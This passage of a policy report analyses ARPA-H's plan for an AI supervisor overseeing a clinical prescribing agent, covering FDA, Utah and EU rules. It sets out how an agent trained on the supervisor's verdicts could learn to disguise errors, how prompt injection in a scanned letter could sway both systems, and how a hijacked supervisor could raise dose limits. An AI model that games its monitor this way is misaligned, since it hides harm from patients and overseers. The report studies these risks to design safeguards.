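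The agent's argument can also sway a clinician who receives an escalated case. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a chapter of a guide for academic medical centres, advises showing reviewers the agent's specific reasoning as well as its proposed action. It also warns that people trust confident, well-formatted output too readily, especially when the system is usually right. Clinicians can heed both points if they see the disputed fact first, in this case the date of the potassium result, and open the agent's full argument afterwards.

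### Time and computing

A supervisor that judges a case without seeing the agent's answer has to repeat much of the agent's work. At the hypothetical price of $1 per deep review, the first stage would cost $10,000 for 10,000 actions, and reading the reasoning in 1,255 disagreements would add $1,255. The pipeline described earlier, which sent only the doubtful tenth of actions to its most expensive stage, cost $1,110. A hospital could reserve the staged check for prescription changes. If those made up a tenth of all actions, checking them would cost about $1,100.

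The design may add less delay, because a supervisor that doesn't need the agent's proposal can start before the proposal exists. It can examine the woman's record while she is still on the phone and update its assessment as she speaks. When the agent proposes 25 mg, the comparison takes a fraction of a second, well within ARPA-H's limit. Only disagreements have to wait for the third stage. An emergency may not leave time for even the first stage, so a patient who reports chest pain should go straight to a person, regardless of either system's assessment.

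Starting early also helps the supervisor catch omissions. If it works through every conversation, then even when the agent proposes nothing, the supervisor will have a list of what should happen. In the earlier example of sudden weight gain, that list would include a call to a clinician.

### Errors that pass anyway

Blinding the supervisor removes only the errors it would have copied from the agent. If both use the same foundation model, the staged design cannot catch errors caused by a gap in that model, because the supervisor will make the same errors on its own.

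The supervisor is also less blind to the agent's reasoning than it seems. The agent chose which questions to ask on the phone, and if it never asked about antibiotics from a walk-in clinic, they won't be in the transcript. The transcript also contains the agent's remarks, such as "your potassium is fine". Removing everything the agent said would leave answers without questions, so the software would have to keep the agent's questions and remove its conclusions.

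The chart can also reveal the agent's view, because ARPA-H wants the agent to document its interactions automatically. A supervisor that finds "potassium normal, suitable for dose increase" in last month's notes has read the agent's opinion as if it were medical history. In English mammogram screening, a blinded reader could similarly look up the first reader's decision in the paper notes, but rarely had time. A software supervisor does have time to check the notes, so the hospital should label every entry the agent writes and withhold those entries from the supervisor during the first stage.

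Finally, when both systems agree, some faults are visible only in the agent's reasoning. The agent may misread the date of one patient's blood test and still order the right dose, then harm another patient the next week by making the same mistake. The supervisor could read the reasoning for a random 2 percent of the 8,745 agreements, or about 175 cases. It can do this overnight because the purpose is to find repeated faults in the agent, not to approve individual doses.

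## What goes wrong when the two systems are joined too tightly

ARPA-H wants the two systems linked by more than the agent's written reasoning. On a single page of its January solicitation, it calls for the "successful fusion" of the clinical agent and the supervisor into one multi-agent system, then tells any team bidding for both to keep them technically independent. The next paragraph describes a remote control protocol that must deliver messages in under 100 milliseconds and that lets the supervisor take "direct live control" of the agent and change the settings of its care management functions.

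Pooled data and a common programming interface also link the teams. ARPA-H said in its September announcement that the builders of both agents will work together on safety benchmarks and evaluation protocols, so the companies being tested will help write some of the tests.

These demands are compatible if independence means only that either system can work with another partner, since two systems that exchange messages can still be replaced. The demands conflict if independence means making different errors, because a link can pass one system's mistakes, or its developers' incentives, to the other. The size of this risk depends on what passes through each link.

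### Training the agent to satisfy the supervisor

The supervisor judges every action within a second or so, while clinicians' opinions are slow and expensive, so a company could be tempted to train its agent by rewarding each action that the supervisor passes. The agent would correct some of its mistakes and learn to present others in a form that the supervisor accepts. After repeated flags for relying on old potassium results, it might start ordering new blood tests or writing "recent laboratory results reviewed" in its notes. If the supervisor's check is shallow, the agent would be rewarded for either change.

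ARPA-H requires independent training in its passage on the supervisor, but that passage does not say whether a company may train a clinical agent on the supervisor's verdicts. Even without such training, engineers who fix flagged errors one by one gradually produce a similar effect, because they repair only the errors that the supervisor can detect.

In the running example, the supervisor catches 285 of the agent's 300 serious errors in 10,000 actions and misses 15. Suppose training removes 200 of the 285, disguises 60 so that the supervisor passes them, and leaves 25 that it still catches. The agent now makes 100 serious errors instead of 300, but 75 reach patients, up from 15. If false alarms also fall from 485 to 100, the flag rate drops from 7.7 to 1.25 percent, and Rogan and Gladen's correction gives a negative estimate of the agent's error rate. Disguising one in 19 of the caught errors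 would double the number that reach patients, even if training corrected all the others.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of divergence in models trained to answer medical and science questions. A second model, the verifier, marked each answer against a checklist written for that question, and its marks were the reward. A panel of three stronger models marked the same answers, but their marks were not used in training. When the verifier was GPT-4o-mini, its marks rose sharply while the panel's levelled off. Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the share of the verifier's newly credited checklist items that all three panel models rejected. In medicine, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the trained model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter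 of its gain by step 450.

With a stronger verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, the share of wrongly credited items in medicine stayed between 15 and 21 percent, with no upward trend, and the HealthBench score kept improving. Before training, this verifier had agreed with the panel on 92 percent of medical checklist items, compared with 83 percent for GPT-4o-mini. A supervisor that met ARPA-H's 95 percent target might therefore resist this pressure fairly well. But when strong models compared whole answers without the checklist, they preferred the original model's answers to those of the model trained with the stronger verifier. The trained model's answers were more complete but did worse on factual correctness, relevance and conciseness. A clinical agent trained this way might write fuller notes but make worse decisions.

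The verifiers made three kinds of mistake, in fairly equal numbers. They gave full credit for meeting part of a requirement, credited things the answer had only implied, or accepted a loosely related statement. If a rule required recent potassium and kidney results, a supervisor that made the first mistake would pass an order with only the potassium result. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues take this to mean that checklist marking in general has these weaknesses. Both verifiers come from OpenAI, however, which may explain some of the similarity.

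### Feedback from the same clinicians

Clinicians' ratings will train both agents, so when a clinician dismisses a flag, her rating is used as evidence that the supervisor was wrong and the clinical agent was right. If she is mistaken, both systems learn her mistake.

Suppose the doctors at one clinic prefer to leave everyone over 70 on 12.5 mg of spironolactone, whatever the blood results. They cancel the agent's proposed increases and uphold the supervisor's flags. After a few months, the agent stops proposing increases for patients like the 71-year-old woman, and the supervisor stops objecting when the agent proposes nothing. She stays on the low dose, and the record shows no disagreement. If the clinic's own doctors drew her case in a random review, they would probably call the agent's decision correct.

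Some local habits have good reasons. A clinic may raise doses slowly because its patients live two hours from a laboratory, and the agent should learn to do the same. The case for teaching this habit to the supervisor is weaker. In ADVOCATE, Kaiser Permanente's clinicians could rate the agents used there, while Duke's clinicians rate the supervisor that monitors those agents. A supervisor trained elsewhere would flag more harmless differences in local practice, but it would also flag the clinic's habit of leaving older patients on low doses.

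### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Preference leakage, described earlier, makes a judge favour models trained on its own writing. Language models can also pick up another model's traits from text that seems unrelated to those traits. This is called subliminal learning. In the original experiment, published in 2025 and described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes acquired the teacher's fondness for cats. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), a student can inherit a trait this way as long as both models share a base model.

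Later experiments show that a shared base model makes the effect much stronger, but they conflict on whether it is necessary. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of animal preferences between an OLMo model and a Qwen model in either direction. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student that shared its teacher's base model became about 17 percentage points more accurate at counting letters after training on the skilled teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions, while a student built on a different base model did not improve.

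*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), on the other hand, found weak transfer between model families. A Llama student trained on a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training. A Qwen student trained on the same numbers named them in 57 to 80 percent. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) detected transfer in small models across differences in starting weights, training data, size and architecture. Among the students that exceeded every untreated control, the probability of naming the target animal typically rose by 35 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model and by 2.5 points when their architectures differed.

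None of these experiments involved a clinical habit, so they do not show that a tendency to trust old blood results would spread in the same way. But they do suggest that if Stanford trained its supervisor on an agent's transcripts, the supervisor might acquire the agent's tendency even if pharmacists had first removed every wrong prescription. Using different foundation models would reduce the danger but perhaps not remove it, especially because clinical transcripts are written in ordinary language. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work in which traits passed between model families more readily through natural language than through numbers. The safer rule is to train neither system on the other's output, filtered or not. ARPA-H's data-sharing terms would make this rule easy to break by accident, because transcripts from one team's agent could end up in another team's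 training set.

### One outdated potassium result

A shared input can make the supervisor fail even when the two systems share nothing in their training. By the end of Phase 1B, ARPA-H wants the clinical agent to process a typical medical record in under a tenth of a second and cut its length by more than half. The summary must score above 85 percent on a measure of how many of the original claims it retains. The supervisor has one second to respond, so an obvious shortcut is to give it the agent's existing summary.

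In the woman's case, the summary could meet ARPA-H's targets but omit the date of her blood test and her stomach bug. The supervisor would then approve the higher dose, and the hospital's log would show that two separately built systems had approved it, although neither had checked the date.

A fault further upstream would be harder to catch. Suppose the hospital moves its laboratory records to a new system in September, and the software stamps each result with the date of the transfer. A potassium result from April now appears to be a few days old. Both systems may have a sound rule that blood tests must be recent, but both will apply it to the wrong date. Using different companies, engineers and foundation models for the two systems would not prevent this. Every patient whose records moved has the same problem, so many errors will occur within a few weeks.

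### The control link

A supervisor that can stop the agent can also stop treatment that patients need. Real declines in the agent's reasoning should be rare. If they happen twice a year and the supervisor checks for them every hour, a false-alarm rate of only 0.1 percent would produce about nine mistaken switches to safe mode over the year's 8,760 checks, so most switches would be unnecessary. If each mistaken switch lasted a day, together they would delay about 12,500 actions a year at a hospital whose agent takes 10,000 a week. One of those actions might be a larger dose of diuretic, the drug that clears excess fluid, for a man who has gained three kilograms in four days.

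Mistaken shutdowns could also have ordinary causes. If the laboratory adopted a new formula for kidney function, the agent's decisions might shift for hundreds of patients on the same morning. A supervisor that looked for sudden changes could easily mistake this for a fault in the agent.

A partial failure that leaves the agent prescribing, such as the stalled laboratory feed or crashed supervisor described earlier, is more dangerous than an outage that stops both systems. If both run on the same servers and fail together, patients lose the service, but the agent cannot prescribe and staff soon notice that nobody is answering the phone.

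The control link also lets an intruder do more harm. Someone who took over the supervisor could raise the potassium limit at which the agent stops increasing doses. If one supervisor oversaw three companies' agents, the intruder could raise the limit for all of them.

An attacker may be able to manipulate both the agent and its supervisor without breaking into either. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in a document it was meant to read as data. In one benchmark it describes, with 1,054 test cases and 30 agents, attacks on an agent built on GPT-4 succeeded about a quarter of the time. That model is old, and newer ones may resist better. In a hospital, the hidden instruction could be in a scanned letter that both the agent and the supervisor read. If each had an independent one-in-four chance of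 following it, both would do so in about 6 percent of cases. If both were built on the same model, they might follow it together in nearly 25 percent.

A supervisor that controls the agent's settings also makes clinical decisions. Suppose it finds the agent too cautious and raises the potassium limit for dose increases from 5.0 to 5.5 mmol/L. When the agent then proposes an increase for a patient at 5.3, the supervisor checks the proposal against a limit it set itself and allows the increase. Under ARPA-H's plan, the supervisor would also track patients' outcomes over the same protocol, so it would report on the results of its own change.

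Syed and colleagues list "authority confusion" among the risks of systems in which one agent directs others. If the patient at 5.3 came to harm, the clinical agent's company could say that it had followed the supervisor's setting, and Stanford could say that the company's agent had proposed the dose. Holding a prescription avoids this problem because the decision goes to a clinician.

### Updates and replacements

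ARPA-H wants both agents to keep learning, and by month 24 they must be able to receive remote updates. Each update puts earlier test results in doubt, because the share of errors the supervisor catches depends partly on the agent it watches. Even a seemingly minor change to the supervisor can matter. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* notes that slightly rewording a prompt can change how strictly a model judge grades.

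The amount of retesting grows quickly. If all three clinical agents reached hospitals and each was updated monthly, the updates would create 36 new pairings a year. Four updates to the supervisor would add 12 more, because each affects all three agents. The review of about 3,300 actions described earlier takes about 275 hours. Repeating it for all 48 pairings would take 13,200 hours, the work of about seven full-time clinicians. Hospitals are unlikely to pay for that, so they would probably use many new pairings without retesting them and rely on results from earlier versions.

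If the agent and the supervisor are updated at the same time, a change in the flag rate can't be explained without new reference judgements. If the rate falls from 7.7 to 5 percent, for example, the agent may have improved, the supervisor may have become more lenient, or the two may have become more alike.

Joint development can also make a poor supervisor hard to replace. A pair that meets ARPA-H's swap criterion at first can gradually stop meeting it. For example, Stanford might add a field for the hazard classes that Atman's engine records, then a rule that depends on the field, and later a threshold tuned to how Atman assigns the classes. Each change would probably improve the supervisor, but after two years, a replacement that could not read the field might perform worse with Atman's agent, even if it were better at medicine. ARPA-H asked bidders to recommend their own data models, programming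 interfaces and tools for making the agents work together, so the teams had no finished standard to build to when they applied.

### What integration is good for

Separation also has drawbacks. A supervisor that received a copy of the agent's decisions every evening would be well protected from interference, but it would detect a tenfold overdose only after the patient had taken it.

The 100-millisecond requirement makes most sense for conversations. If the agent begins to tell a patient on the phone to stop all her heart tablets, the supervisor has to interrupt before the sentence ends or soon afterwards. A fast link is also useful when a bad update spreads. Staff might need an hour to notice the problem, find the right person and switch the agent off. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a week takes about 60 in that hour, and if a bug makes one in five wrong, it makes about 12 errors.

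A close connection also gives the supervisor better evidence. If it can see which laboratory entry the agent opened, it can tell whether the agent used an old result or misread a new one. The prescription looks the same in both cases, but the two faults need different repairs. With a shared log format, Stanford could send the company 40 examples of the same fault, along with the agent's version number, and the company could correct every hospital's copy overnight by remote update.

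These benefits depend mainly on the supervisor receiving evidence from the agent quickly and being able to stop an action. The supervisor does not need to change the agent's settings, and neither system needs to train on the other's output. However, faster repair carries the risk described earlier, that the company's engineers correct only what the supervisor flags.

### Loosening the links

A fixed, open interface is the cheapest remedy, and ARPA-H already wants the control protocol to be open source. Messages would follow a published format that changes perhaps once a year, with notice to everyone. Each proposed action would come with the same basic facts, including the patient's words, the data the agent used and the date of each result. Atman could still send its hazard classes in an optional field, but no supervisor could require them. The Johns Hopkins laboratory could test this occasionally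 by connecting its own simple supervisor. A fixed format makes it easier to replace a weak supervisor and harder for custom connections to accumulate. It does not address errors that both systems make, and it delays the use of new kinds of evidence.

**Separate access to source data** would help more with the woman's prescription. Before approving a change in spironolactone, the supervisor would ignore the agent's summary and request her latest potassium and kidney results, with the time of the blood draw, from the laboratory system. This is far quicker than reading the whole record because the supervisor needs only a few values for each type of prescription. In the earlier example, the supervisor missed 72 of the agent's 300 errors, 60 of them because of a common cause. If 40 of those 60 arose in the agent's summaries and 20 in the original records, separate access would expose the 40 to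 the supervisor's checks and cut the total missed to 34. The other 20 would stay hidden because burst blood cells in a sample or a wrongly dated laboratory entry make the source data themselves misleading.

To protect the supervisor's verdicts from the effects of training, evaluators need cases that neither team has trained on. Because the builders will help develop the safety benchmarks, the Johns Hopkins laboratory should write or collect these cases without them. It should also report only overall scores and retire some cases after each round, because detailed results would show engineers what to fix. These cases can reveal that an agent has learned to satisfy the supervisor, but preventing this requires a rule that companies may not use the supervisor's verdicts as a training reward. Clinicians' findings from a random sample of actions are a better source of corrections than the supervisor's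 flags, because the sample includes errors that the supervisor missed.

Evaluators could check whether a company was keeping to that rule. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that gives a judge known biases, and studies how they lead to reward hacking in training. Similarly, Stanford could give one test copy of its supervisor a harmless weakness, such as leniency towards notes that end with a guideline's publication year. If a company's agent began to end its notes that way after working with that copy, its training would almost certainly have used the copy's verdicts.

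Two other techniques would help a company that still wanted to train its agent on an AI judge's marks. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random part of the marking checklist at each training step, so that the model cannot rely on a simple template to score well. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a warning signal that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the checklist in view, then measured how much less likely it was to produce the same answers without it. This gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the outside panel's marks, and it stopped narrowing at about the time real improvement stopped. Both methods are much cheaper than expert review, but they were designed for models that answer questions, so a company would need to test them separately on an agent that changes prescriptions.

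The hospital would know which system had changed if it updated only one at a time. It would run the new version in shadow mode beside the old one and keep the old one ready in case it had to go back. Full retesting after every update takes too much time, but the hospital can automatically test each update on a set of planted errors with known answers. Clinicians could save the full review for changes of foundation model. If each agent had two such changes a year and the supervisor had one, the hospital would need nine full reviews, or about 2,500 hours, instead of 13,200. Planted errors may miss a growing overlap between the two systems, so the ordinary random sampling would have to continue between full reviews. Urgent security fixes could not wait their turn, and the hospital would have to accept less certainty after them.

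The supervisor should have a short list of stop commands instead of power over the agent's settings. It could hold one action, suspend one type of task or switch the agent to safe mode, and each command would page a clinician who could lift it. Hospital staff would handle any change to a potassium limit. The supervisor would then never judge a limit it had set, and an intruder who controlled it could not order the agent to overdose patients. The intruder could still approve the agent's own dangerous proposals or halt treatment for everyone. Suspending one type of task at a time reduces the harm from false alarms, but a clinician must be available to answer the page.

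None of these measures decides what happens if the supervisor itself stops working. ARPA-H describes safe mode as something that the supervisor triggers, which is no help after it has crashed. If the supervisor were unavailable for 0.5 percent of the year, or about 44 hours, and the agent continued without it, some 2,600 actions would go unchecked, including about 78 serious errors. If the agent stopped altogether, patients could lose their only quick contact with the clinic. A safe state between these two might look like this:

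| Task | What happens while the supervisor is silent |
|---|---|
| A patient reports chest pain or severe breathlessness | The agent connects the patient to a person at once |
| A dangerous laboratory result arrives | The hospital sends it to the clinician on call |
| The agent proposes a new drug or a different dose | The proposal waits for a clinician or for the supervisor's return |
| A patient is on an established prescription | It continues unless a new result or symptom makes it unsafe |
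| A patient wants to move an appointment | The agent carries on as usual |

The hospital's prescribing software should block the agent's orders when the supervisor fails, because a faulty agent might not stop itself. The software would accept orders only while it received a regular signal from the supervisor, and would refuse them after a few seconds without one. A frozen supervisor can sometimes keep sending this signal, so the software should also require a new verdict for each prescription. Kaiser Permanente could test this during its shadow-mode deployment by switching the supervisor off without warning and counting how many of the agent's proposed orders would have gone through.

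## Who supervises the supervisor

A hospital that tests its safeguards by switching the supervisor off has to decide who may order this, who reads the results and who can insist on repairs. In the United States, the FDA settles part of this by deciding which medical products companies may sell. ADVOCATE's two agents are supposed to reach the FDA by different routes.

### Two routes through the FDA

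The clinical agent needs market authorisation. ARPA-H requires developers to design the agent as an AI-enabled medical device and expects them to ask the FDA early how it would classify the agent. Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. An agent that changes prescriptions by itself may have no close equivalent, and the company would then have to show a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness directly.

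ARPA-H wants the supervisor to be qualified as a Medical Device Development Tool. The FDA's *Qualification of Medical Device Development Tools* (2023) defines such a tool as a method, material or measurement for assessing a device's safety, effectiveness or performance. The tool's developer proposes a "context of use", which states what the tool measures, who uses it and within what limits, and then collects evidence that the tool works in that context. Manufacturers don't have to use a qualified tool, but if they do, FDA reviewers accept its results within that context without checking again whether it is suitable.

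None of the 21 qualified tools listed in the FDA's *Medical Device Development Tools (MDDT)* is an AI system that monitors another one in live care. The list includes two questionnaires for people with heart failure, a database of lethal heart rhythms, and computer models of how implants heat up in an MRI scanner.

Part of STEWARD's job fits the category well. The FDA guidance lists methods for post-market surveillance and tools for validating device algorithms as possible uses, so Stanford's figures on how often an agent relies on old potassium results could count as evidence about that agent. But according to the same guidance, a product intended to aid the treatment of patients in ordinary care "would likely be a device and would not be an MDDT". Holding the woman's spironolactone prescription changes her treatment, so that part of the job probably needs market authorisation too.

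Apple's feature for tracking atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, is both a cleared device and a qualified tool. Stanford could seek both statuses for its supervisor, STEWARD, although ARPA-H's solicitation names only tool qualification. If Stanford sought only qualification, hospitals would depend on STEWARD to stop dangerous prescriptions when the FDA had assessed it only as a measuring instrument. A company could instead submit its agent and the supervisor together as one device. The FDA would then see evidence on the pair that patients get, but a hospital that wanted to replace a weak supervisor might have to wait for a new authorisation.

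The context of use should name the agents, versions and foundation models in the tests, because the share of errors a supervisor catches depends on the agent it monitors. If the supervisor were qualified for "clinical AI agents" in general, reviewers could rely on its verdicts about an agent that shares its blind spots. The FDA already expects more evidence for a tool that works across many types of device, as ARPA-H wants the supervisor to do.

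Updates complicate both routes. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, the maker of an AI device can describe future changes and how it will test them in advance, rather than file a new submission for each. The agency may also reconsider a tool's qualification if the basis for it changes, which could happen if a supervisor keeps learning. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure AI devices' performance after release and detect when it declines, but the request did not require anyone to run a supervisor.

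### Whether a clinician's approval is better

Many doctors object to this arrangement. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, accepts that AI tools can help but thinks they should not practise medicine on their own. Adding a second AI does not resolve his objection, because still no licensed person has considered the patient. The evidence that AI systems can share errors strengthens his case. A doctor can also notice that a patient sounds confused and ring her daughter, and a licensing board can make the doctor explain a decision.

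Supporters of AI supervision reply that clinicians cannot review everything, and that their approval of what they do review often adds little. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal even when the evidence points the other way. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced readers scored about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent.

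Language models can have a similar effect. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians written cases with a chatbot's advice. Those who received some deliberately wrong advice scored about 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for those who received only correct advice. Every participant had taken a course on using AI, so training alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

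### Google's test of physician oversight

Google has tested a design in which a doctor reviews every case. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a system that interviews patients by text but may not give them individual medical advice. One agent asks the questions. A second checks the first agent's replies for medical advice and rewrites them if necessary, and a third drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient. A primary care physician later reads the case, edits the drafts and decides whether to send the message or see the patient. Google calls this asynchronous oversight because the doctor doesn't have to be present during the interview.

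The researchers compared g-AMIE with 20 early-career physicians and with a second group of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants, all working under the same restrictions. Actors played the patients in 60 invented scenarios, once for each group. Twenty experienced physicians oversaw the work without knowing whether a person or an AI had conducted the interview, and other physicians rated the results.

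g-AMIE did well. An automated rater found that its leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7 percent of scenarios, compared with 63.3 percent for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3 percent for the early-career physicians. It avoided individual advice in 90 percent of interviews, about as often as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and more often than the physicians. The overseers sent its message, edited or not, in 93.3 percent of scenarios.

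The overseers' own contribution was less impressive. Vedadi and colleagues' figures show that the overseers' edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in about 4 of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. The independent physicians judged the overseers' edits to the patient message inappropriate in 43.3 percent of cases. However, overseers reliably removed facts that g-AMIE had invented and often added a warning or a more urgent referral, which the ratings may not fully reflect.

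Automation bias cannot be the whole explanation, since the overseers didn't know which cases came from a machine. They had no training for the task, could not question the patients themselves, and found the long notes tiring to review. The overseers' edits tended to help the two human groups, whose drafts left more room for improvement. All the patients were actors, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study. The study is still good evidence that a doctor's signature on a capable system's work does not guarantee a better decision.

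The study also shows that universal approval saves little time. Overseeing g-AMIE took a physician about 40 percent less time than a full text consultation did in an earlier study. At that rate, the same doctors could see about two-thirds more patients. In the example given earlier in this report, a supervisor that selected cases for review let one clinician cover 13 times as many patients as checking every action did.

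Poor human review is a reason to use clinicians where they add most, but it doesn't show that a second AI would do better. That question remains open because nobody has yet compared human and AI supervisors on the same patients with the same clinical agent. ADVOCATE's outside studies could do so by sending some cases to STEWARD and others to a physician using a screen like g-AMIE's.

### Prescriptions without a prescriber in Utah

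Utah has gone beyond laboratory studies. Since January 2026 it has allowed an AI system from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The system asks the patient questions, checks the prescription history, and sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. It would therefore not be allowed to increase the woman's dose, which an ADVOCATE agent would do routinely.

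Human review is meant to shrink in stages, but published accounts of the stages differ. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), physicians review the first 250 patients. Healthesystems adds that they then review the next 1,000 after the fact. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, applies the figure of 250 to each class of drug, with about 10 percent of renewals sampled after that. The difference matters because a sample spread across all drug classes could easily miss a rare danger confined to one. Even if reviewers found no serious error in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2 percent.

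Progress has been slower than planned. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, with doctors approving every renewal. An earlier status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents in about the first three months. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a determined attacker might exploit, but the office judged that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

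In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. Where the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved the renewal 97 percent of the time. The second review could only raise the agreement rate, because it excluded renewals that the first physician had approved. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal on the information that the AI had collected, so they would probably not have known about a stomach bug if it had never asked about one. The state has since begun an independent review.

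That weakness would be smaller if the system could open the patient's full medical record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered requiring this access for the pilot, and weighed the advantages against how little information clinicians often have when they renew prescriptions. That comparison is fair for judging whether the AI is worse than current practice. But a reviewer that also lacks the record is a poor check on what the AI has missed.

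Physicians thought that 31 percent of the AI's referrals to them were overly cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. But the state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Any company that sells an automated clinical service is likely to have the same incentive to refer fewer cases.

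The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had started, and in April it called for an immediate suspension. The state continued the pilot but dropped two drugs, and the state and the board now have a joint working group. When Nolla Health proposed an AI that writes new prescriptions for acne creams and gels, it met with the board first. That pilot began on 5 October 2026, and the board chose the physician who oversees the reviews.

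| Stage of Nolla's pilot | What physicians review |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Every prescription, before it goes out |
| Next 400 patients | Prescriptions already sent, once a week |
| After that | At least 10 percent of prescriptions, once a month |

A monthly check can reveal a recurring error in the software, but too late for the patient whose prescription reveals it. That delay is tolerable when the likely harm is red or peeling skin. When a drug can disturb the heart's rhythm, the prescription must be checked before the patient takes the drug, which is what ADVOCATE's supervisor is meant to do.

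State permission does not replace FDA authorisation. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) explains that both state and federal law technically bar AI programs from handling prescriptions. Utah waived its own rules, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. That is an enforcement decision the agency could reverse, and it gives the ADVOCATE companies no assurance about an agent that changes doses.

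### Nurse practitioners as a model

American medicine already has rules for clinicians who treat patients without a physician present. Nurse practitioners assess patients and prescribe drugs under arrangements that vary by state, of which Vedadi and colleagues describe three. Some nurse practitioners practise independently under their own licensing board. Others sign a collaborative agreement with a physician, which defines what they can do and may include audits of charts or prescriptions. The rest work under the direct supervision of a physician, who delegates particular tasks.

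ADVOCATE's plan most resembles a collaborative agreement, because the hospital lists what the agent may do and someone audits its work. Parts of this model suit AI agents well. For example, a new agent could start under direct supervision and earn wider permission for each task, as Utah's companies are supposed to. August AI, which has permission for another renewal pilot there, needs regulators' written approval before it reduces human review.

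But one nurse practitioner's bad habit harms only her own patients, while an update can give every copy of an agent the same bad habit overnight. An agreement with an agent should therefore apply to one version and lapse when the company changes the foundation model. A nurse practitioner can also lose her licence, and can recognise when a case is beyond her training. According to TechTarget, Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has argued for a licensing framework for AI, which remains a proposal. Suspending an agent's licence would stop it from treating patients, but the threat of suspension would be a deterrent only because the company would lose money.

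### Human oversight in European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output, stop it and stay aware of automation bias. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, autonomy and setting.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action, so an arrangement like ADVOCATE's could in principle comply. But the overseers must be natural persons, so a company could count a supervisory agent only as one of the technical measures that help people oversee the system. A hospital where nobody had the skill or authority to stop the clinical agent would not comply, however accurate the supervisory agent was.

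The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. An ADVOCATE company that wants to sell in Europe after the programme ends in late 2029 should expect to meet these duties.

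### Who pays and who holds the switch

ARPA-H pays for the supervisor during the programme. Afterwards someone else will have to pay for computing, maintenance and retesting, even if Stanford follows ARPA-H's strong preference for an open-source supervisor. FDA qualification would not determine who pays, because the FDA leaves fees to the tool's developer and use of the tool is voluntary.

The clinical agent's company and the hospital are the most likely to pay for the supervisor, and both would gain from fewer flags. In the running example, reviewing flags takes 64 hours a week. At an assumed $150 an hour, that costs about $500,000 a year. A looser threshold that halved the flags would save $250,000 a year, which would be easy to see in the budget. The supervisor would also miss more errors, but these would be much harder to notice, because people with heart failure often go into hospital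 anyway and few doctors would trace one admission to a dose that two AI systems had approved.

An insurer that pays for those admissions has more reason to keep the supervisor strict. ARPA-H wants the Phase 2 studies to produce cost data that public insurers such as Medicare can use to decide what to cover. A fixed fee per supervised patient, separate from the fee for the clinical agent, would at least ensure that nobody earns more by flagging less. The hospital would still have to pay for reviewing flags, so it shouldn't set the threshold alone either.

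ARPA-H expects each health system to control the clinical agent according to its "organizational objectives" as well as the supervisor's findings, which gives managers considerable discretion. Someone must be able to switch off a supervisor that is blocking urgent treatment, but the company whose agent is being supervised should not have that power. A sensible rule would give it to a named senior clinician, end each shutdown within hours and require automatic notice to the regulator.

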